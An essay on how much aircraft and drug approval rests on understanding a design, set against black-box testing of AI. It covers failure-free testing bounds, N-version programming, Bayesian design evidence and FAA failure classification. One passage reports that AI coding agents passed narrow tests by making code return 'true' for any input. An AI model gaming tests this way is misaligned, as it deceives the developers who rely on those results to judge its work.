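# How much aircraft and drug approval depends on understanding the design, and what that implies for AI systems judged by tests

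## The claim that aircraft and medicines are trusted on tests alone

Airliners and prescription medicines need government approval before they reach the public. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, both after reviewing a great deal of test data. AI developers also test their systems heavily, but they mostly cannot explain in any detail how a trained model arrives at a given output. They rely on *black-box testing*, judging a system by its outputs for given inputs without examining its internal workings. They largely lack *design understanding*, which is knowledge, held by people and open to review, of what a product is made of, what it is meant to do, and how it produces its harms and benefits.

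People who would accept AI systems on test results alone often cite aircraft and medicines as precedents. The weak version of their claim is that passengers and patients do not understand the products they rely on. This is true but gives little support for relying on tests alone, since engineers and pharmacologists may understand those products on their behalf. The strong version is that regulators approve products because they performed well in tests, that in many cases nobody, including the maker, could explain why they worked, and that the safety record is good anyway. If so, requiring an explanation of an AI model would hold it to a standard that other trusted products never met. Shen (2022) argues more generally that interpretability, meaning people's ability to understand how a model reaches its outputs, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in AI.

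### How an airliner and a new drug win approval

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design. The agency and the applicant first settle which regulations apply, and the agency writes special conditions for novel features that existing rules do not cover. The applicant then proposes how it will show compliance with each requirement, by engineering analysis, inspection, laboratory and ground tests, flight tests or a mixture of these. FAA staff, together with company engineers authorised to act for the agency, check drawings, calculations and test reports against the requirements, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA issues the type certificate once it finds that the design complies. The factory needs separate approval, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA can order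 changes across a fleet if a defect appears in service.

A drug developer starts with chemistry, laboratory studies and animal studies, and submits the results to the FDA before giving the compound to people. Phase 1 trials, usually in a few dozen volunteers, test safety and dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs of an effect in a larger group of patients, and phase 3 trials, often with thousands, typically assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. The company then files an application with the trial results, the animal toxicology, a description of the drug and how it is made, and a proposed label. FDA reviewers from several disciplines examine the application, and the agency approves the drug for a stated use if the evidence shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Most candidates never reach approval. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom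 Center, which studies health law, attributes the length of trials to the difference between bodies and computer models: patients vary in genetics, age, illness and prior treatment, and a drug that looks good on a screen may miss its target or have a dangerous side effect.

The amount of trial evidence the FDA expects is changing. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency's draft makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default but leaves the legal standard unchanged. The firm also sees a recent emphasis at the FDA on the "biological coherence" of the whole evidence package. If the firm is right, the FDA may ask for fewer trials while paying more attention to whether a result makes biological sense.

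### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London published the most careful case for the claim that medicines are trusted on tests alone in 2019. He was answering critics who wanted doctors to avoid AI systems whose diagnoses nobody can explain.

London first grants that the critics' ideal is respectable. He traces it to the Greek idea of a *techne*, a productive science whose practitioners know why their methods work. Structural engineers meet this ideal. Before they build a bridge, they know which properties of the site and materials matter, can put values on them, and can simulate the bridge's behavior under load to within a practical margin of error. They can therefore justify each decision to an outsider.

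But London argues that engineers can do this only because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, while physicians lack such knowledge. The biology of many diseases is uncertain, and so is the way many treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

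London argues that medical theories have often been wrong as well as incomplete, and that this has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Investigators testing beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped their trial early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. London also reports that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and that half of those that reach phase 3 fail there. Most of the failed drugs presumably had a plausible rationale.

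London therefore concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful empirical validation deserves more weight than explanation. A randomised trial can establish that a treatment causes an improvement even if nobody can say how. He thinks the same holds for a diagnostic model, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice".

London's conclusion comes with conditions that demand much more than a good benchmark score. He wants regulators to confine each AI system to the tasks for which somebody has validated it, much as a drug's label lists its approved uses. He wants testers to look for the circumstances in which accuracy breaks down, compare the system with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and keep auditing it after deployment. He also limits his argument to fields where people lack causal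 knowledge, which he says excludes structural engineering. He does not discuss aircraft, but designing an airframe is much closer to designing a bridge than to treating depression. His reasoning therefore doesn't support the claim that aircraft are trusted on tests alone, and arguably counts against it.

Defenders of that half of the claim need a different history. *The Kutta Condition of AI*, a post on a personal blog, argues that aeronautical engineers worked for decades with incomplete theory, but built conservatively, monitored intensively, learned from operation, and ended up with one of the best safety records in transport. A blog post is weak evidence for such a broad historical claim. Even if the account is accurate, early builders who lacked a full theory of why wings lift still knew what they had built the wing from and what they wanted it to do.

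In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard collect more medical examples from writers on London's side of the debate. The cardiologist Eric Topol describes electroconvulsive therapy as highly effective for severe depression although "we have no idea how it works", and doctors used penicillin and acetaminophen widely for decades before anyone understood their mechanisms. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept these examples as a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque systems from medicine altogether, but they dispute that greater accuracy necessarily benefits patients. A diagnostic model helps a patient only if a doctor interprets its output sensibly and acts on it, and they cite research in which experts were more inclined to reject an algorithm's advice when they found the algorithm opaque, even where following the advice would have produced better results.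 A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that black boxes are generally more accurate, at least on the kind of structured data common in medicine.

The point about benefit seems right, but it weakens London's argument less than it first appears to. A trial can measure whether doctors ignore a system, provided it tracks patients' health and not just the model's accuracy, and London asks for such trials. The objection does rule out approving a medical model on its accuracy alone.

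### What FDA officials have said about black-box models

Robert Califf, a cardiologist who was then FDA commissioner, made this comparison before Congress in April 2024. In an exchange about AI in medical devices, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Oversight of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2024), Representative Stephen Lynch asked what the agency was doing about algorithms that nobody can explain. "I do not think it is explainability that is really the issue," Califf answered. He compared AI to aspirin, which doctors know a lot about and know works for particular things, though they are not sure exactly how it works for each disease. The trade publication Pink Sheet, in *The Aspirin Test For AI?*, summarized his testimony as a rule that regulators need not know how medical AI works but must make very sure that it does.

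Califf also warned that a model which learns as it goes may get better or worse, and that if nobody tends it, "it can go wrong in really bad ways". He said this had worried him during his years at Alphabet. He proposed constantly checking the algorithm's predictions in practice as a substitute for explaining how it works, but told the committee that American health systems were not set up to do this. The best-known official statement of the aspirin comparison therefore depends on monitoring that, by his account, was not yet in place.

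Other officials were more guarded. Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem* covers a meeting on AI in drug development. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy in the FDA's drug centre, said there that not all models have to be explainable, and that it depends on how a company uses the model and how much risk that use carries. She emphasised transparency, saying the agency wants to know about the training data, the methods, and why the developers chose a particular technique. Her colleague Hussein Ezzeldin said that an opaque model offered as the only piece of evidence would be "a hard pill to swallow", but that he would count agreement with data from elsewhere as some validation. A third official, whom the article does not name, used antidepressants as her example. Researchers know that SSRIs, the common type, block the reabsorption of serotonin in the brain, but she said "we have no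 clue" how that relieves depression. Her point, though, was that understanding comes in degrees, and that people typically do not work with models they do not understand at all.

FDA officials also differed in their views. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*, Hilary Marston, the agency's chief medical officer, worried that a black box would cause trouble because FDA reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application. All these remarks rest on the legal premise that the FDA does not require companies to know a drug's mechanism of action, the biological process by which it produces its intended effect. Ouyang (2024) starts from the same premise in *What to do about AI in health?* and asks whether a safe and effective AI model should need a full explanation.

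All of these officials were talking about AI tools with a defined medical or scientific job, such as reading mammograms or helping to analyse data for a drug application. The output of such tools can usually be checked against a right answer, or at least against independent data.

### From medical tools to general-purpose and AI-built systems

In 2026 the comparison moved to AI models in general. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying in May that future models should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A month later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for binding regulation in an essay. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the essay as saying that "the best analogy" for AI is "to cars, airplanes, or drugs", since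 these are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people "if designed or operated poorly". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted rigorous testing and auditing of frontier models, with power to block or reverse a release.

Both men were arguing for more scrutiny than AI developers then faced, and neither said that tests are enough. Amodei's phrase about poor design even suggests that they are not. Still, Hassett's proposal in particular treats drug approval mainly as proof of safety before release, and doesn't specify what those proving it would have to understand. The licensing idea did not get far. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes resistance from the technology industry and from within the White House, and a writer at Just Security judges that the eventual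 executive order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. The order does provide for a black-box test, a government benchmark that the same writer says is meant to detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity.

At least one company already accepts AI-written software on the basis of its behaviour, without human review of the code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes how his firm, StrongDM, builds software under two rules: humans must not write the code, and humans must not review it. The team writes scenarios, which are descriptions of what a user wants to accomplish, and often stores them outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot change them to match the code. It runs the software through these scenarios thousands of times an hour, against working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and estimates what fraction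 of the runs would satisfy the user. The team adopted this method after agents passed narrowly written tests by making the code return "true" whatever the input. McCarthy does not justify the practice by comparing it with drug or aircraft approval, so his essay is evidence that the practice exists, not that people defend it with that comparison. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that the team builds security infrastructure, and argues that existing regulatory frameworks are not prepared for software made this way.

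### Four kinds of understanding

London's examples all concern ignorance of how a treatment works. For a century nobody could explain how aspirin relieves pain, but chemists knew throughout that time which molecule was in the tablet. Saying that doctors "did not understand" aspirin fails to distinguish between several things a person can know about a product, and regulators may require some of them but not others.

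A product's *composition* is what it is made of. A manufacturer can state how much acetylsalicylic acid a tablet contains and check the next batch against that amount.

A system's *intended function* is what its makers mean it to do, stated in enough detail that someone can recognise a departure from it as a fault. For example, an autopilot's altitude-hold function should keep the aircraft at the altitude the crew selected. Without such a statement, a tester has nothing to judge the results against.

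The *mechanism of harm* is the way the product causes damage. Aspirin can make the stomach bleed because it suppresses prostaglandins, substances that help protect the stomach lining. A doctor who knows this can guess which patients are at risk of bleeding.

A drug's *mechanism of benefit* is how it helps the patient. Aspirin eases pain by suppressing prostaglandins, which make nerves in injured tissue more sensitive. This mechanism is unknown for lithium and only partly known for SSRIs, where the first step in the chain is understood but the later ones are unclear.

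The strong claim needs regulators to do without all four. Aspirin and lithium show at most that doctors have done without the last.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Part of the dispute is statistical. Statisticians can calculate the lowest failure rate that a given number of failure-free trials supports, and so how far testing alone can go, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and cannot establish this. The texts of aviation and drug rules are the most direct evidence of what kinds of knowledge an authority requires, but they are poor evidence of how thoroughly engineers and reviewers apply the rules or whether the knowledge improves safety.

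Approval records reflect practice more closely, because they show what regulators accepted, including drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. But they omit candidates that a company dropped early because its scientists understood enough to foresee problems. Accident and recall investigations are biased in nearly the opposite direction. They can establish that missing or mistaken design knowledge contributed to a particular disaster after the product had passed its tests. But they don't cover products that nobody understood and that never hurt anyone, so they can't show how often poor understanding leads to disaster.

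Experiments on AI systems give the most direct evidence, because researchers can check whether a model that behaved well in tests also behaves well elsewhere. Their results hold for the models and set-ups used, and both change quickly. The comparison with aircraft and drugs can expose a double standard if critics demand of AI what they have never demanded of medicine. Whether the older standard is good enough for AI depends on whether AI systems resemble drugs or aircraft in the ways that made testing them informative.

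## How much failure-free testing can prove

A product that has run for a long time without failing probably doesn't fail often. But a thousand-hour test will usually miss a fault that appears once in a million hours, so testers need to know how low a failure rate a clean record supports. They can work this out with a short calculation that applies to patients in a drug trial as well as to hours of running software.

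### The 3/T bound

If a product fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and its past running doesn't affect its chance of failing next, the probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). A product with a high failure rate would probably fail during a long test, so a test without failures is evidence against high values of λ. Testers conventionally rule out every value that would have given the product less than a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so after T hours without failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T.

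For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and for separate trials, the number of trials replaces the number of hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for safety software. For example, a shutdown system must handle 30,000 demands without failing before anyone can claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

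Aviation authorities want a failure that could bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with the bound takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the system would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would need about 340 years.

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure. The bound is 3/3,000, so the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, close to a thousand could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial result. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the company would have to give the drug to 30,000 patients and again see no cases.

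Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, express the same limit as a prediction. If a system has run for T hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running another T hours without failing. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, its chance of surviving a further t hours is T/(T + t). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing then has about one chance in 100,000 of lasting a billion more.

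### When the bound applies

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because developers kept "plugging in the numbers" without checking the assumptions. In a typical case they describe, a client wants to use an existing operating system for a critical job and produces logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The bound would seem to support a failure rate of around 3 in 100 million hours. But an operating system keeps information in memory, so its response can depend on everything that has happened since it started up. Each run from start-up to shutdown therefore counts as a single trial, and the logs contain far fewer trials than hours.

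The test must also have caught every failure, and each input must occur as often in the new use as in the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two patterns of input must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software, for example, has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The developer's records usually won't include that combination, because maintenance isn't normal use. If it occurs now and then in the client's application, the software will repeatedly fail to do its job, even though every other input matches the records.

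In another of their examples, a developer assured a team of assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The software did not need location data, and the developer had tried to avoid creating a dependence on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. More hours of ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the signal would have been present throughout. The assessors found it because they suspected this hidden dependence and tested for it.

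Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that assessors usually need to know about a program's internal design as well as its record, but that such knowledge is rarely enough by itself to establish the required reliability. Their conclusion gives little support for relying on either tests or design review alone.

### Why debugging does not solve the problem

The best-known analysis of the problem for aircraft is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

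This figure is the average wait for one failure. A 95% bound requires stronger evidence, and the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to provide it. Butler and Finelli also note that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers might hope to save time by using failure data from debugging. They run a program until it fails, fix the fault, and run it again. The failure rate usually drops after each fix. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to these improvements and extends it to predict how reliable the program will become.

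Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. According to the fitted curve, the engineers would reach this level after removing 23 bugs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these estimates are generous, because they depend on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

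In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) explains why the returns diminish. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers fix those early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. He cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. In a command-and-control system he analysed, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

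Littlewood thinks a more serious objection for safety-critical software is that the final fix may introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault could be. A cautious assessor should therefore treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the last change. The growth model is then of no use, and the assessor must return to the 3/T bound.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

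Engineers have also tried to avoid very long tests by commissioning several versions of a program from different teams and using the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. A few million test runs would be enough to support the claim about each version, and engineers could then calculate the rate of joint failures by multiplication.

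Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

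Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and one way to do this is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, the points are in line. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson believed that the specification was clear and that the students had not thought through the geometry. Students from both universities made the shared errors, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several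 of them.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They claimed that multiplying the failure rates may badly overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding. Later theoretical work suggested that versions can fail together even if their programmers share no misconceptions, because some inputs are harder than others to handle correctly. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

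Some evidence favours using different versions. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Airbus flight-control systems built this way had accumulated an enormous amount of flying time with apparently no critical failure. But a manufacturer cannot use that record to calculate in advance how reliable a new system will be. Testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently at the level aircraft need. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably have to wait more than a thousand years to see a joint failure, and until then the versions would look independent.

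The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to generate many versions from one specification. Versions generated by the same model seem likely to reflect at least as many shared misconceptions as versions written by students at two universities, although Knight and Leveson's experiment cannot show whether they do.

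### What design evidence adds

All the calculations so far treat the product as a black box. If the software is simple enough, an assessor who also knows how engineers designed and checked it may start with good reason to think it contains no dangerous faults.

Suppose that, before any testing, an assessor puts the probability that a program is fault-free at 0.90. If it isn't, the assessor expects it to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. The program then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. A fault-free program would certainly have done this, while a faulty one would have had a chance of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is fault-free is now

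0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96.

If the program is fault-free in this sense, it will never fail dangerously because of a design fault. The assessor can therefore give it at least a 96% chance of running for the next billion hours without such a failure, if the starting assumptions were right. Without the design evidence, the same 10,000 hours supported only about a one in 100,000 chance of doing so.

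The result depends mostly on the prior probability. The table below gives the probability that the program is fault-free after the same clean test, for different priors and different failure rates in a faulty program.

| Prior probability of no faults | If a faulty program fails once in 10,000 hours | If a faulty program fails once in 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
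| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When the suspected fault is rare, 10,000 hours of testing barely change the assessor's mind. More testing of the same kind can't supply the confidence, so it has to come from what people know about how engineers specified, built and checked the program. Littlewood and Rushby mention a formal specification that accurately captures the safety requirements and a mathematical proof that the program meets it. They also think the traditional checks on aircraft software are best understood as a way of building this kind of confidence.

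Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an assessor might combine design evidence with test results. If design evidence makes the assessor 95% sure that a system has no faults, n hours of failure-free testing make another 10n hours without failure likely. Testing before the system enters service also needs to support only its early use, not its whole lifetime. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the fleet might accumulate only 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing could justify. The first year's flying then supports the second year's, and so on.

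The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this step-by-step method when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that people who fly early take a greater risk than those who fly later, but argue that the early risk is still acceptably low.

Littlewood and Rushby use the same idea to defend part of the case for combining two systems. A nuclear plant, for example, might have a complex main shutdown system and a very simple backup. Assessors estimate the probability that the main system will fail when called on, and separately the probability that the backup contains any dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby prove that if assessors knew both figures, they could safely multiply them. This avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found, because whether the backup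 contains a fault doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. In their worked example, a main system that fails once in 1,000 demands and a backup with a 1% chance of being flawed give a combined failure probability of about 2 in 100,000, half of which is an allowance for causes that could make both systems fail.

### Are the priors just guesses?

A sceptic can object that no evidence supports the 0.90 in the example. Littlewood himself made a strong version of this objection in 2000. He wrote that there was little data on how reliable software is when engineers follow a given development process. Even good data would describe the average program, and the one under review might be much worse. In 2012 he and Rushby suggested that assessors could credibly claim that a carefully verified program has between a one in 100 and a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. But they admitted that there was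 "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection".

Researchers have tried to make these judgements less arbitrary. One approach, formalised as *conservative Bayesian inference*, is to ask the assessor for only a few modest beliefs and assume the worst about everything else. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the procedure, which is to take every prior that fits the available evidence, update each one on the test results, and report the least favourable answer. Another approach, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, is to base the prior on the operating record of earlier, similar systems.

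These methods reduce the guesswork but still need some real evidence to start from. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when this evidence is weak and successive tests may not be independent, further successes beyond some point can lower the confidence that a cautious assessor may claim. A very long run of successes would also occur if each test largely repeated the one before, and an assessor who must assume the worst will lean towards that explanation.

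The objection shows that nobody should take a figure like 0.90 literally, or claim 0.999 because a company followed a respected procedure. But it doesn't support relying on testing alone. An assessor who rejects all design evidence as guesswork still has to predict how the system will behave, and can give only even odds that it will run without failure for as long again as it already has. The objection is also weaker for familiar kinds of software. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the service record of the most rigorously checked aircraft software supports the confidence engineers placed in it.

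AI systems have much less of this support. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2025 that developers arrive at a machine-learning system's behaviour by experiment and cannot feasibly understand its inner workings well enough to justify strong confidence that it is free of faults. They recommended surrounding AI components with simpler conventional systems that can detect and contain the AI's errors. If they are right, the prior probability that a large AI model has no dangerous faults should be close to zero, and failure-free tests alone support little more than the 3/T bound.

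### When testing is enough

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception to their argument for systems that rarely receive input. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in each hour of flight. A system that receives one input a month has far fewer. If testers can run each of its inputs in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same 10⁻⁹ target falls from over a million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli left such systems outside the scope of their paper because slow systems aren't usually considered real-time. They also warned that these systems tend to do more work on each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

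*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) uses this opening to argue for rough estimates of software reliability. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, worried that engineers were leaving software out of their risk calculations or giving it an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹. They might then spend money improving a mechanical part when the software was more likely to fail. He thought an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would often be enough to prevent this.

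Ashmore calculated that 4.61 million successful tests would support a failure rate of no more than one in a million with 99% confidence. His team's automated set-up ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could finish them in under eight minutes. For a small enough program, testers can try every possible input, which gives a much stronger result than a statistical estimate. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, which the same computer could test in less than four hours.

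He acknowledged that this works only for some software. Testers need an automatic way to recognise a wrong answer, and the specification they check against may be wrong. Real-time software would need 4.61 million hours of testing for a comparable claim. He also listed black-box software as a problem, because the tester doesn't know what information it carries over from one input to the next. If its answers depend on that information, testing every input proves little, so even his favourable cases require some knowledge of the program's internals.

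Ashmore's method requires each run to be a fresh draw from the situations that users will meet. StrongDM tests its AI-written software by running user scenarios thousands of times an hour. At 5,000 runs an hour, a day without failures would give 120,000 clean runs, and the bound would be one failure in 40,000 if the runs met that requirement. But running a limited set of scenarios over and over mainly shows that the software handles those scenarios.

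The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain shows how much the required failure rate matters. Littlewood reports that the plant's software-based protection system was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, then reassessed the whole plant's safety and found that rate good enough. Supporting it with 99% confidence would take about 4,600 failure-free demands, compared with 46,000 for the original rate. Either number is manageable for a system that responds only in emergencies, and Littlewood says testers later ran a test on the larger scale.

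The same arithmetic applies when drug manufacturers check a batch of medicine. Suppose contamination affects 0.1% of the units in a batch, and an inspector tests 20 units chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the inspector will find the problem only about 2% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the inspector would need to test about 3,000 units, and many of these tests destroy the unit. If contamination affected 10% of the batch, the same 20 units would reveal it nearly nine times in ten. Sampling is good at catching widespread manufacturing errors, but a company that wants to avoid rare ones has to know and control how it makes the product, which is why drug rules require process validation.

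Whether testing is enough therefore depends on how rare the failures have to be. If a third of patients recover on a drug and a fifth on a placebo, a trial with a few hundred patients in each group will usually detect the difference. London was right that such a trial can establish a benefit nobody can explain. The same trial would probably miss a fatal reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, and no practical test could show that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours.

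## What aircraft rules require people to know about a design

Aviation authorities ask manufacturers to work out how each system on a new airliner could fail, what each failure would do to the aircraft, and what in the design keeps the dangerous failures rare. They do not ask manufacturers to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing, but tests check parts of the analysis and provide most of the evidence for some parts of the aircraft.

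Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, the main American rule on this, requires a manufacturer to design an airliner's systems so that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from any single fault. Less severe failures may happen more often. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rule, explains that the earlier criteria dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were much less interconnected. Under those criteria, a manufacturer could certify an aircraft with a hidden fault that needed only one more fault to cause a catastrophic failure. The new version took effect in September 2024 and covers new applications, so nearly all airliners now in service were approved under older versions.

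The FAA's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an acceptable way to comply, but a manufacturer may propose another. It refers engineers to two industry documents, whose current editions are ARP4754B, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety.

### Automatic pitch trim, from hazard to failure rate

Most airliners have a small wing at the tail, called the horizontal stabiliser, whose angle affects whether the nose tends to rise or drop. When the angle is right, the nose stays steady without anyone pushing or pulling on the controls. An automatic pitch trim system adjusts the angle as the aircraft changes speed or burns fuel.

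The manufacturer starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. Before settling the details of the hardware and software, engineers write down what the trim system should do and consider each way it could fail to do it. On a hypothetical aircraft, the trim might stop working but trigger a warning light, so the pilots would know to trim by hand. That would be a minor failure. If the trim stopped without a warning, the autopilot might hold an increasing force until the pilots disconnected it and the nose suddenly pitched. The engineers might call that major. If the system drove the stabiliser to its limit near the ground, the pilots might be unable to hold the nose up, and the failure would be catastrophic.

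The engineers had to know the system's intended function to make this list, and each entry describes how harm would occur. The classification then determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and the *design assurance level*, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. The table shows how these usually correspond.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
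|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

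The engineers might argue that a trim runaway should have a milder classification because the pilots can switch off the motor. The FAA allows them to count on the crew, but they have to check that the pilots will get a clear sign of the failure, recognise it and have time to act. They also have to consider what happens if the pilots respond late. Pilots and human-factors specialists advise on these questions, sometimes with simulator trials. The agency does not think anyone can yet put a credible probability on crew errors.

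For the catastrophic case, the engineers have to estimate a rate. Suppose that the trim computer sends a false command once in a million flight hours, and that a separate monitor should then cut power to the motor. The monitor also fails once in a million hours, and nobody notices until a mechanic tests it. If mechanics test it every 500 flight hours, the chance that it has already failed when the computer goes wrong is at most 500 in a million, or 0.0005. The rate of uncontrolled runaways is then at most

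10⁻⁶ × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

This is half the permitted rate. If mechanics tested the monitor only every 5,000 hours, the rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the limit. The test interval is therefore a mandatory part of the maintenance programme.

The 2024 rule adds two limits for pairs of faults like this one, in which one fault can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden fault must not exceed one in 1,000, and once it is present, the other fault must occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The trim design meets both limits. They prevent a manufacturer from using an extremely reliable computer to make up for a monitor that is often not working.

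The multiplication works only if the computer and the monitor fail independently. Engineers have to look for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, a shared sensor, fluid leaking onto both boxes, or a burst tyre that cuts both sets of wires. Anything they find counts as a single failure, and with narrow exceptions, a single failure must not be catastrophic, however rare. A tester who watched the trim system work perfectly for 10,000 hours could easily miss a shared power supply that an engineer with the wiring diagram might find in an afternoon.

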